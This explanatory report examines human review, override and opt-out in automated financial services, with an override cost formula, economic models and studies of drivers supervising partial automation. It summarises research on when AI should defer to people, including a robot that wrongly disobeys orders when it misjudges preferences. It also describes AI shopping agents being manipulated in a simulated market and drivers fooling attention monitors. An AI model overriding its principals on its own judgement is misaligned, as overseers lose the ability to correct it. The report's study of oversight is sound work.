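# Human oversight and opt-out options in automated finance: the case for them and the evidence on their use

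## What control people keep over automated financial decisions

Automated financial services use computers to invest, save, lend or pay without a person deciding each step. Many leave customers some control, such as the ability to stop a trade, turn off a feature or reach a person. How useful these options are depends largely on the kind of decision and on what happens when the customer does nothing.

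### Four systems at work

A robo-adviser is a service that chooses, and often manages, an investment portfolio by algorithm. Suppose a customer invests $10,000 with a target of 60% stocks and 40% bonds, and stocks then rise by 25% while bonds stay flat. The account now holds $7,500 of stocks and $4,000 of bonds, or about 65% stocks, so the customer is carrying more risk than they chose. To rebalance the portfolio, the system sells $600 of stocks and buys $600 of bonds. Wealthfront is one of the large American robo-advisers, and according to its help page *How often do you rebalance my Automated Investing Account?*, it checks for this drift daily. It allows more drift in assets with larger targets, and it sells at a gain only when it judges that the benefit exceeds the estimated tax.

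Hello Digit, an American savings app company, used an algorithm to move money out of customers' checking accounts and promised never to take more than they could afford. In August 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, issued an order against the company. In *Hello Digit, LLC*, the CFPB found that the tool routinely caused overdrafts.

Lenders also automate decisions. Hughes (2019), in *Driverless Cars, and the Prospect of Level 5 Automation in Banking*, gives the example of a card issuer that sorts applicants by credit score. It automatically approves an applicant with a score of 820 and rejects one with 590, while a member of staff reviews one with 680.

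The newest case is the AI agent, a system that uses tools and accounts someone has given it to carry out multi-step tasks, such as making purchases or transferring money. An agent might reorder household goods when they run low. Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) gave examples like this to 4,073 American adults in September and October 2025. Only 1% said they had used a financial service in which AI acted for them without following preset rules, and most of those who described the service named ordinary automation, such as overdraft protection or automatic transfers. Another 29% were unsure whether they had used one. People often do not know what kind of automation they already have, which makes it hard for them to supervise it.

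### Decisions for the customer and decisions about the customer

The robo-adviser, the savings app and the agent make decisions for the customer. The customer signed up and owns the money, and the system is supposed to pursue their goals. A lender's scoring model, however, makes a decision about the customer, and the lender chose and built it to limit its own losses.

This difference limits what kind of control makes sense. A customer can reasonably cancel a trade in their own account, but an applicant cannot have the power to cancel a loan refusal, since every refused applicant would use it. An applicant can instead have human review, in which a person reconsiders the automated decision at the applicant's request, or a way to refuse automated assessment from the start. Some legal systems grant rights of this kind. The check on the 680 in Hughes's example is different, because the "driver"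 who he writes will "grab the steering wheel" works for the lender, and the lender decides which cases get a second look.

Americans say they want control over automated decisions made about them and on their behalf. In the Consumer Reports survey, 77% thought consumers should have the right to opt out of AI decision-making on major matters such as loan approvals or insurance pricing. Asked what would make them more comfortable with agents acting on their behalf, 47% chose being able to reach a human at any time to override or stop the agent, and 45% chose approving each action in advance. A quarter said nothing would make them more comfortable. Hardly any respondents had tried these services, so the answers show how appealing the options are but not whether people would use them.

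### Review, override and opt-out

*Review* means looking at an automated decision, before or after it takes effect, with the information needed to judge it. An account history that shows only "sale, $600" barely meets that definition, because the customer also needs to know the target allocation, how far the portfolio had drifted from it and the likely tax.

*Override* means replacing or stopping a single automated decision while leaving the system on. For example, a customer might block one sale and let the next go ahead.

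*Opt-out* means leaving the automated system altogether, or refusing to be subject to it. People can also opt out of one function and keep the rest. Betterment, another American robo-adviser, has a feature that shifts a portfolio from stocks towards bonds as the customer's goal date approaches. According to Betterment's *Rebalancing and Auto-Adjust Disclosure*, the firm turns this feature on for eligible customers who accept its recommended mix. Betterment's *How do I turn auto-adjust on or off?* lists the few taps needed to turn it off. Stopping the firm from selling holdings to correct drift is more trouble, because customers have to email the support desk.

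### One rebalancing decision under three settings

The $600 sale can reach the customer in three different ways.

Under *advice only*, the system recommends a trade but doesn't make it unless the user acts. Often it sends an approval prompt, a request that a person confirm an action before the system carries it out. Zoe Financial's *Trade Proposal Generation Approval* describes such an arrangement for professional advisers. When automatic rebalancing is off, the platform queues each proposed trade and emails the adviser to approve or reject it. If nobody answers, the account stays at 65% stocks, and that share climbs further if stocks keep rising.

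Under *default execution*, the system acts unless the user overrides it, so a customer who ignores the message ends up back at 60% stocks. To use the override, the customer needs notice and some time before the trade. If the system sells as soon as the drift crosses a limit, the customer can only buy the stocks back afterward, and in a taxable account the sale may already have produced a tax bill.

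Under *locked execution*, the system acts and the user cannot override individual decisions. Vinovest, a wine investment platform, does not let users turn off active rebalancing because, according to its help page *Can I turn active rebalancing off?*, doing so could affect the whole portfolio and its performance. Wealthfront comes close to this on timing, since it does not guarantee when it will place a trade and recommends a traditional online broker to customers who care about that. Someone who objects to the $600 sale can still take their money elsewhere, but that is a large step to take over a minor disagreement.

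A single product can give customers different levels of control over different decisions. According to Betterment's disclosure, customers can stop all sales made to correct portfolio drift, but the disclosure describes no way to veto an individual sale. Asking whether a company "offers control" therefore makes little sense without specifying the decision.

The effect of inattention also depends on the setting. With advice only, an inattentive customer misses the good trades along with the bad ones, while default or locked execution carries out all of them, including the mistakes. Anyone who expects customers to be busy has to consider which error does more damage, and the answer is unlikely to be the same for a portfolio that needs a small correction as for a nearly empty checking account.

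### Where the comparison with cars came from

Talk of software that would manage people's money for them spread through the financial technology industry from about 2018. That June, Quartz reported a prediction by Kenneth Lin, chief executive of the personal finance company Credit Karma, that "autonomous finance" could arrive in about five years. Software would refinance people's debts and invest their spare cash, eventually without needing their permission. Financial Planning's *Wealthfront reveals plan to evolve its automated advice* quotes Wealthfront's chief executive, Andy Rachleff, describing a similar plan for a service that would receive a customer's pay, cover the bills, top up the emergency fund and invest the rest. Rachleff later told The Block (2019) that the firm had aimed to "automate and optimize all of your finances", which one of its engineers shortened to "self-driving money".

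The comparison was a promise of relief from chores and of expert help that ordinary people could afford. Lin likened this help to the chauffeurs and financial advisers that the rich already had. In *The ‘Google Maps for Money’*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Strange (2019) imagined an app that would plan how a person could reach their goals and adjust the plan when problems arose. Four years later, the same firm's *Money on Autopilot* (a16z, 2023) argued that generative AI finally gave the idea a chance to work.

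Strange, Personetics and Alameda treated customer control mainly as a condition of trust, or as a stage that customers would grow out of. Strange explained that many companies asked customers to approve each recommended action "to combat distrust". *Self-Driving Finance* (2019), a sales text from the banking software company Personetics, said that features like adaptive cruise control had won over many sceptical drivers, and looked forward to customers taking their hands off the wheel. Alameda, writing for the Spanish bank BBVA in *‘Self-driving’ banking*, promised that accounts would always act with the customer's consent. None of the three gave catching the software's mistakes as the reason for keeping the customer involved.

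The engineers' scale for automated cars defines more strictly who does what. SAE International, the professional body that maintains the scale, lists six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes the human's role in plain language.

| Level | Name | What the human does |
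| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No automation | Drives; the system only warns or steps in briefly |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Drives and monitors; the system helps with steering or with speed |
| 2 | Partial automation | Drives and monitors; the system helps with both |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Stays available and takes over on request |
| 4 | High automation | Rides, within limited service areas |
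| 5 | Full automation | Rides anywhere |

At Level 2 of SAE International's scale of driving automation, drivers keep their hands on the wheel and must be ready to step in with or without warning, which driving studies find people do unevenly. SAE assigns roles by the system's design and not by the driver's behaviour, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. Financial options have the same gap between role and behaviour, since a customer who has an override is formally a supervisor even if they never open the app.

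Writers on finance have borrowed the levels of driving automation loosely. Fintech Takes' *Why Self-Driving Money is So Hard* puts scheduled transfers at Level 1, transfers under a rule the customer wrote at Level 2, and transfers an algorithm chooses at Level 3. It reserves the top two levels for services that can move money between accounts at any institution. These levels depend on who sets the rule and where the money can go, and have little to do with who monitors the transfers. The newsletter also describes the driver of a Level 4 car as still paying attention, which does not match the regulator's description. The three settings are a better guide for money. The comparison with cars is also weak because a driver can notice within seconds that a car is leaving its lane, while a badly run portfolio can look like ordinary bad luck for years.

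### The design aim today

*Consumer Agency and Control*, one of nine principles in the Consumer Finance AI Standard from the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, states the case for control more fully. It holds that people have a right to "understand, oversee, and override" what AI systems do autonomously on their behalf. Under the principle, customers must explicitly authorise an agent for a defined scope and period, and open-ended permissions must lapse unless customers renew them. Customers must be able to see a near-real-time log of what triggered each action, what the system did and how much money it involved, and to pause everything without closing the account. Above set thresholds of value, irreversibility or complexity, human review must be available before the action or immediately after it.

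The standard is a benchmark for companies and regulators, with no legal force of its own. It goes well beyond the approval prompts that Strange described, because the log and the thresholds are meant to help someone find a mistake and limit the damage. Customers might not read the log, though.

### Real work and reassurance

An option is useful if it meets at least one of three conditions: people use it when they should, using it improves their results, or it leads the provider to behave better because customers could leave. An option that raises trust without meeting any of these conditions only reassures people.

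In the Consumer Reports survey, 53% of respondents said that the option to opt out of AI-based decisions would increase their trust in a financial company's use of AI, a larger share than chose any other measure listed, including independent audits. A *reassurance effect* is a rise in trust or uptake that comes from the mere presence of an option, whether or not anyone uses it or benefits from it. Some people show *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than the alternative. Being able to override the algorithm can help these people if it persuades them to use a good service. But if they then use the override badly, the feature that attracted them worsens their results, a conflict known as the *performance–control trade-off*.

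Discipline is the hardest of the three conditions to observe, because a threat to leave can work without anyone leaving. It requires customers who notice poor service and can switch easily, and a provider that would lose more if they left than if it treated them well. But according to Fintech Takes, every $10 billion that savers kept at Marcus, Goldman Sachs's consumer bank, cut the parent company's cost of capital by $80 million, so the bank had good reason not to build software that would move deposits to a better rate elsewhere. Hello Digit paid redress only after a regulator ordered it to.

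### What a low rate of use can mean

Suppose that two customers in a hundred ever switch off automatic rebalancing. This rate would not support a company's claim that its customers are satisfied, or a critic's claim that the switch is only for show, because the other ninety-eight could include at least three different groups.

Some people who leave the system on have looked at what it does and approve, or would approve if they looked, so they have no reason to turn it off. Others have never opened the settings, and the default stays in place through *inertia*, the tendency to leave a default alone because changing it takes attention or effort. People who do open the app may still fall into *automation bias*, accepting what an automated system says without enough checking. The rest want to stop the sales but are deterred by having to email a support desk, by a tax bill, or by a warning that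 makes leaving sound reckless.

Counting how many customers use a control is not enough to tell these groups apart. If use jumps when a company replaces the email with a toggle, the old procedure was deterring people. If customers leave the system alone while it works well and step in when it makes a clear error, they are probably watching and content. If they do nothing even after the error, contentment probably isn't the reason, and records of who opened the notice can help separate those who never saw it from those who saw it and gave up. High use also needs careful interpretation, because a customer who cancels every sale in a rising market may be undoing the protection they signed up for.

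## Theory: when an override should help and when it should hurt

An override lets a customer stop good decisions as well as bad ones. People who argue for overrides usually focus on the bad decisions, but these are rare in a reasonably reliable system. Even a slight tendency to interfere with good decisions can therefore cost the customer more than they save by catching mistakes.

### Counting the good decisions too

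For a single decision, the net value of an override is

e·h·G − (1 − e)·f·L − c

where e is the system's error rate, h is the share of errors the customer catches, and G is the gain from catching one. On the other side, f is the share of sound decisions the customer wrongly overrides, and L is the loss each time. The last term, c, is the cost of attention, which the customer pays for every decision they check, whether or not they change it.

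Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong. The customer catches half of the 20 errors and gains £100 each time, or £1,000 in all. The customer also overrides 5% of the 980 sound decisions and loses £30 on each of those 49 overrides, or £1,470 in all. Ten of the 59 overrides are right. The customer ends up £470 worse off, before counting their time, even though they caught half the errors and left 95% of the sound decisions alone.

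The override helps on balance only if f is below about 3.4%, with the other numbers unchanged and ignoring the attention it requires. This limit falls as the system improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and the number of sound decisions that could be spoiled rises slightly. The table changes only the error rate and keeps the customer's habits the same.

| Error rate (e) | Gain per 1,000 decisions | Loss per 1,000 decisions | Net before attention costs | Highest f at which the override pays |
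| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | £2,500 | £1,425 | +£1,075 | 8.8% |
| 2% | £1,000 | £1,470 | −£470 | 3.4% |
| 1% | £500 | £1,485 | −£985 | 1.7% |
| 0.5% | £250 | £1,493 | −£1,243 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | £50 | £1,499 | −£1,449 | 0.2% |

A more suspicious customer cancels more decisions, which usually raises both h and f, so suspicion alone doesn't solve the problem. The customer has to be able to tell wrong decisions from sound ones. At a 2% error rate, they must be about 15 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a sound one, and at 0.5%, about 60 times as likely.

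The time spent checking decisions can outweigh the remaining gain. At the 2% error rate, a customer who wrongly overrides only 1% of sound decisions gains £706. If each check takes a minute, the customer spends nearly 17 hours to earn about £42 an hour, which some people would accept but many would not.

The cost of each kind of mistake matters as much as the error rate. Suppose an app moves small sums into savings, an overdraft costs £35, and wrongly cancelling a transfer costs 10p in lost interest. If 2% of transfers cause an overdraft, even cancelling transfers at random would save the user money on average, though cancelling all of them would end the savings plan.

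Engineers have long weighed errors this way. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an analysis in NASA's technical reports archive, compares how well people and machines detect failures, based on their misses and false alarms, the harm each does, and how often failures occur. The override formula applies the same reasoning to a person checking a decision a machine has already made.

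### What only the customer knows

A customer may have a tuition bill due in March. An algorithm that has data only on their investment account will keep buying stocks with money they are about to need. The customer can correct this error, which no improvement in the algorithm's market forecasts will fix.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine should defer to a person in this way. Its robot is designed to benefit a person but is uncertain what that person wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a decision, as an approval prompt does. If the person always allows helpful actions and stops harmful ones, proposing is never worse than acting at once, and it is better whenever the action could be either helpful or harmful. In the override formula, this person has an h of 100% and an f of zero.

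The result depends on the person choosing well. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to give an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The case for deferring is stronger when the machine is more uncertain and weaker when the person is more prone to mistakes.

A customer could also tell the system about the tuition bill without having any power over individual trades. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) formalize this reply in *Should Robots be Obedient?* They compare a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants and then chooses the best action for that goal. Obeying every order is optimal only if the person never gives orders that work against their own preferences. Otherwise, the second robot can do better.

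But this proof assumes that the robot has an accurate model of what people care about. When Milli and colleagues left some of the things that mattered to the person out of the model, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and it could do worse than one that simply obeyed. The tuition bill is one such omission. The researchers conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience when omissions are likely. This is some reason to keep the customer's override even if the software is claimed to be able to work out what the customer really wants.

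Some robo-advisers are designed to use clients' knowledge but not their guesses about the market. In *PreFER* (2026), the client accepts a proposed investment or rates how well it suits them, and the software updates its estimate of their appetite for risk and proposes another. It sets its market outlook beforehand and doesn't change it during the exchange. *Robo-advising* (2019) simulates a system that learns from the client's portfolio choices, and finds that it performs better when the client makes smaller mistakes. Asking for information therefore reduces the damage from clients' bad judgement but doesn't remove it.

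### How often to consult the client

If clients' answers contain both information and error, asking them more often is not always better. In *Personalized Robo-Advising*, Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019) model a robo-adviser that asks its client at regular intervals how much risk they want to take. Between those dates, the client's circumstances may change without the adviser finding out. Recent returns also bias the client's answers, so that they ask for less risk than they really want after a fall and more after a rise. Capponi and colleagues note that this bias works like a client overriding the proposed portfolio.

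Waiting longer between consultations leaves the adviser with older information, but it also lets good and bad months average out, so the latest returns distort the client's answers less. In the paper's approximation, a client with both changing circumstances and some bias has a single best interval. It is longer when markets are more volatile or the client reacts more strongly to them, and shorter when the client's circumstances change more often. A client with no bias should be in constant contact with the adviser, while one whose circumstances never change needs only the first conversation.

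Capponi and colleagues illustrate their formula with values that include a 5% chance each month that something in the client's life changes their tolerance for risk. The average gap between the client's true risk tolerance and the adviser's estimate is about 18% with monthly consultation, about 12% with a consultation every four months, and about 18% again with one a year. These figures come from assumed behaviour, so they don't establish four months as a rule for real customers.

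Fixed dates also make clients' judgement look better than it would be if they chose when to get in touch. Capponi and colleagues expect that clients given this choice would get in touch after extreme returns, when their judgement is most distorted. An override that is always available encourages them to intervene at those times. Wealthfront's guidance, which they quote, limited clients to one change of risk score a month and encouraged anyone attempting more than three changes in a year to try another investment manager.

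The same authors estimate what it costs to give in to a nervous client. In their simulation, a portfolio holds 60% stocks while the economy grows. When a recession begins, that share either stays at 60% or is cut by three-tenths, to 42%. Over ten years, $10,000 grows on average to $18,810 if the share stays the same and to $17,400 if it is cut. Cutting narrows the range of outcomes but hardly helps in the worst cases. At the 1st percentile, both portfolios lose about 12%.

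Much of this result comes from assuming that stocks offer a better return for their risk during recessions, which Capponi and colleagues base on historical averages. They also assume that everyone can tell when a recession has begun. A client who has just lost their job has a sound reason other than panic to hold fewer stocks. The simulation is evidence against overrides that react to the market, but not against those that reflect a change in the client's own life.

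### Whether anyone will be watching

Even a system with complete information about the customer would have faults, and the customer has more reason than anyone to look for them. This argument holds only if people with the power to step in keep paying attention. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites research finding automation bias even among people who kept formal authority over the decision.

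In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) show that inattention can result from incentives rather than a psychological failing. In their model, an employer gives the final say to either a worker or an AI. The AI identifies the best option with a fixed probability and no effort, while the worker's chance of finding a good one depends on how hard they try. Workers try harder when they have the final say, because their findings are more likely to affect the decision. But whoever has the final say, a better AI makes workers' effort less likely to matter, so they try less and may "fall asleep at the wheel".

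In the simplest version of their model, where the employer and the worker want exactly the same thing, a worker with no AI tries hard enough to find the answer every time. With an AI that finds it half the time, the worker's effort drops until they also find it only half the time, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 75%. The worker's perfect success rate without AI comes from the simplified mathematics, but even when that rate is below 100%, adding a decent AI to a conscientious worker can make the combined result worse.

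This result is less worrying for customers managing their own money, because they are both the employer and the worker. If a correct answer is worth 1, the effort in this example offsets 0.5 of the benefit without the AI and 0.125 with it, so the net benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.625 even though the answers get worse. It may therefore be sensible for a customer to check less. However, Athey and colleagues assume that everyone knows how reliable the AI is, and a customer who overrates it will check too little.

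Their original setting fits a lender better, since the loan officer who reviews borderline applications makes the effort while the lender takes most of the loss from a mistake. Athey and colleagues find that the AI should have the final say if it is reliable enough, and that it must be more reliable the more closely the worker's interests match the employer's. If the worker's effort is very sensitive to the AI's quality, the employer may even do better with a deliberately less reliable AI, or with one biased towards choices the worker dislikes, because either keeps the worker alert. The employer's payoff doesn't include the applicant's interest in a correct decision, so none of these arrangements is designed for the applicant.

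In the override formula, this means h is likely to fall along with e. If the error rate falls from 2% to 1% and the customer's catch rate halves to 25%, the gain from catching errors drops from £1,000 to £250 per 1,000 decisions. The better system is still worth having, because seven or eight errors go uncaught instead of ten, but the override has lost most of its value as a safety device. A customer who stops checking altogether also stops making wrong overrides, so the override then neither helps nor hurts.

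### The value of being the one who decides

People may want control even when it brings them no money. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) first found the terms on which each participant was indifferent between keeping a decision and handing it to another participant. They then asked how much the participant valued two lotteries with the same payoffs and odds as those two options, but with no decision attached. If participants had cared only about money, they would have valued the two lotteries equally. Most had instead accepted a lottery they valued less in order to keep the decision.

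The override formula leaves out this real benefit. In the example with a 2% error rate, a customer who understood the costs and valued the right to intervene at more than £470 over 1,000 decisions would be better off with the override, ignoring the attention it requires. Calling that choice a mistake would be as odd as calling it a mistake to pay extra to drive a manual car.

But customers rarely see the £470, because the loss is spread across dozens of trades and nobody tells them how they would have done if they had left the system alone. It is also unclear how well the finding applies to software, because the participants gave up control to another person. And the wish to decide might be satisfied at less cost by letting customers set their portfolio's target, or by giving them an override they like having but hardly ever use.

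### What the threat of leaving can do

Discipline changes a different part of the formula, the provider's error rate. If fear of losing customers leads a provider to cut this rate from 2% to 1%, that prevents ten errors in every 1,000 decisions and saves £1,000. This equals the full gain from catching half the original errors, without requiring customers to check decisions or risking wrong overrides. Customers who never open the app also benefit.

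This argument mainly supports opt-out. A provider that charges a percentage of the assets it manages loses little when a customer blocks one trade, but it loses the fee when the customer moves the money elsewhere.

Customers see returns more easily than they see mistakes. Capponi and colleagues argue that clients who distrust algorithms will be less forgiving after a loss, even though market returns are partly random. A provider that keeps 60% in stocks through a recession could therefore lose the most customers, even though this is the better policy in Capponi and colleagues' simulation. The threat of customers leaving would then push the provider towards portfolios that feel safe. That threat should work better against errors that customers can recognise, such as an overdraft caused by an automatic transfer.

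*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a market with no such discipline. An AI agent shops for consumers among six sellers on one platform and must always buy something. The agent tends to favour products near the top of the list, as real AI shopping agents do. The platform earns money from sellers' bids and chooses how much those bids affect the ranking. The sellers choose their bids and how aggressively to tailor product descriptions to the agent. The platform and sellers each learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without communicating. Consumer surplus, the quality of the product minus its price, ends up 37.1% lower than in a fair market.

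Affonso then let consumers override the agent at random. Overriding 10% of its recommendations reduced the harm from 37.1% to 33.7%, a 9% reduction, and overriding 50% reduced it to 15.1%, a 59% reduction. Affonso concludes that human oversight helps but is not enough as the main defence.

The simulation assumes that an overriding consumer ignores the agent and picks the highest-quality product, which at Affonso's prices is also the best value. An override therefore never makes the consumer worse off, and checking takes no time or effort. Real shoppers would do worse whenever they replaced a good recommendation with a poor choice of their own. But they might gain more per override than the simulated shoppers, because people don't intervene at random and would probably focus on recommendations that looked wrong. The percentages are best read as the exploitation that remains even when careful,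 well-informed humans make half the purchases.

Removing the agent's biases eliminated almost all of the harm and worked far better than any override rate Affonso tried. When the same weakness affects every customer, fixing it once takes less effort than asking each customer to guard against it.

### When many customers override at once

Affonso's consumers override independently of one another. Investors in a falling market don't, because they are reacting to the same news.

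If stocks fall by 25% while bonds stay flat, the $10,000 portfolio with a target of 60% stocks will hold $4,500 of stocks and $4,000 of bonds. To restore the target, the system has to buy $600 of stocks just when buying them feels most reckless. One customer who blocks the trade affects only their own account, but if a large share of customers do so, the market loses steady buyers when it is already short of them. If those customers also sell their stocks, they add to the fall.

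Capponi and colleagues put the assets under American robo-advisers at more than $600 billion in 2019. If all of that had been in portfolios like this one, rebalancing would have meant buying about $36 billion of stocks, and if every customer had left the stock market, they would have sold about $270 billion. Both amounts are small compared with a US stock market worth tens of trillions of dollars, so a panic among these customers alone would probably not cause a crash. It could matter more in thinly traded assets, or if automated services managed a much larger share of people's savings.

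Bunching can leave the customer worse off even if it has no effect on prices. Someone who wrongly overrides 3% of sound decisions is below the 3.4% limit and comes out ahead if each wrong override costs £30, since about 29 of them cost £882 against the £1,000 gained by catching errors. But if ten of those overrides come during a crash and cost £90 each, the wrong overrides cost nearly £1,500 in total, which exceeds the gain even though the override rate is still 3%.

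Removing the override would not necessarily make markets calmer. Accounts that run on the same algorithm also trade together, and an algorithm that sells when prices fall would deepen the fall even if no customer intervened. Customers who stopped those sales would help steady the market, so whether mass overrides are stabilising depends on whether the software was about to buy or sell.

A provider could make customers wait a few days before an override takes effect, which would give some of them time to calm down. The delay would also hold up a customer who needs cash for a tuition bill. The provider could ask for a reason and let urgent withdrawals through, but frightened customers would soon learn which reasons let them skip the wait.

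## Driving studies: how well people supervise partial automation

The value of an override depends heavily on how many of the system's errors the person in charge catches. Researchers have studied this closely in cars with partial (Level 2) automation. Many drivers supervise these systems badly, for reasons that only partly apply to automated finance.

### Why better automation makes supervision harder

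If a car's steering went wrong every ten miles, its driver would stay alert and get plenty of practice at correcting it. With a failure only every 10,000 miles, the driver might go most of a year without having to do anything. When the steering did fail, the driver would probably be thinking about something else and out of practice. The situation would also probably be harder than average, since the software couldn't handle it.

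*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) first set out this argument, mainly about operators of industrial plants. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may handle it like a beginner. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over in an emergency has no time to do this.

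Attention is another problem. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps, but somebody still has to notice when it stops working.

Bainbridge calls the monitor's task "impossible" when a person must judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because human judgement isn't good enough. Bainbridge also concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. But companies usually sell automation to the public by promising that customers will have less to learn.

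### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

One remedy is to make drivers keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this at Volvo Cars with 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. The drivers supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes while following another car. That car then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene.

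Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities did not prevent these crashes. Victor and colleagues attributed them to a mismatch in expectations, in which drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they needed to act. The researchers concluded that carmakers should either build systems that don't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is still in charge.

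The 28% is not an estimate of crash rates on real roads, then or now. Drivers on a carmaker's test track may have assumed nothing there could hurt them, and a garbage bag isn't very alarming. But a more recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, also found that people supervising automation acted later than people driving manually and had less time left before a collision. Most of the manual drivers acted before the hazard had fully developed.

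### How drivers adapt to reminders

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab studied what drivers learn from reminders. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 people, all new to partial automation, who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, measured attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a reminder, then gave louder warnings, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

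The 14 drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in a little over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how the reminder worked and how little they had to do to silence it. The fall in escalations was a misleading measure of their attention, because they looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each reminder.

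The sensor also made the opposite mistake, since about half the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. This is a small study, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. However, IIHS also followed 29 people driving a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks, and found that they ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than off. Drivers in a group that started after Volvo had updated the attention reminders were still distracted more than 30% of the time they used the system. The researchers couldn't tell whether differences between groups came from the software, partly because they had changed how they recruited drivers.

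IIHS also rates the safeguards in these systems. To earn a "good" rating, a system must monitor the driver's gaze and hands, and stop the car if the driver ignores its warnings. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. None earned a good rating for driver monitoring.

Chinese regulators have since rejected the steering-wheel test as sufficient on its own. In August 2026, Tesla recalled 2.74 million cars built in China to add monitoring by the cabin camera, according to Hilotin's *Tesla recalls 2.74 million China-built Model 3 and Y EVs*. But drivers can fool cameras too. Some in China had reportedly placed plastic doll heads near the rear-view mirror to imitate a face looking forward.

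### What the crash records show

*Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers 956 crashes allegedly linked to Tesla's Autopilot. In 109 crashes where a Tesla hit something in its path, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 where it would have been visible for ten seconds or more. In a set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Drivers crashed even though they had satisfied Autopilot's checks on their engagement.

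NHTSA's figures come from crashes, so they leave out cases where a driver prevented one by stepping in. They therefore cannot show what share of errors drivers catch. The agency also found gaps in Tesla's crash data that make the overall crash rate uncertain.

When drivers tried to adjust the steering to correct a small error, Autopilot resisted and then switched its automatic steering off. The rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from getting involved. In 55 crashes, drivers appeared to have turned off the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. One Tesla owner interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said it was easy to switch Autopilot off by accident while trying to prove that their hands were on the wheel. Financial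 services can create a similar problem when they let customers turn off all rebalancing but don't let them block an individual sale.

Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's warnings. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that the software update had reached 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars by January 2026, probably far more than if owners had needed to change a setting themselves. It is less certain how well the update works. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported at least 20 crashes involving updated cars. When NHTSA tested the update with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began. Drivers also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it, according to Auto Dealer Today. Those who dislike being monitored are probably the least likely to choose such a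 safeguard.

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also requires the driver to watch the road. In March 2026, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) described nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise that its cameras were impaired, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Bainbridge worried about this kind of alarm failure. NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a recall. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described further deaths in crashes where one of the two systems was reportedly engaged. Redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about these crashes.

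Another way to deal with unreliable supervisors is to build systems that don't need them. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and its president compared the technology to power windows. But in July 2026, IIHS reported that Waymo's driverless cars had crash rates 68% lower than those of human drivers. The two findings aren't a controlled comparison, because Waymo's cars operate only in selected areas, but they show that a system can be safe without a customer watching it if the company makes it good enough to work alone.

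### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the system, and often the reputation of the company behind it. An Observer column, also called *Moral crumple zones*, gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

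Blame falls on these people because they were present, had the controls, and were in charge under the rules. The designers who gave them too little information or time had made their decisions long before the accident.

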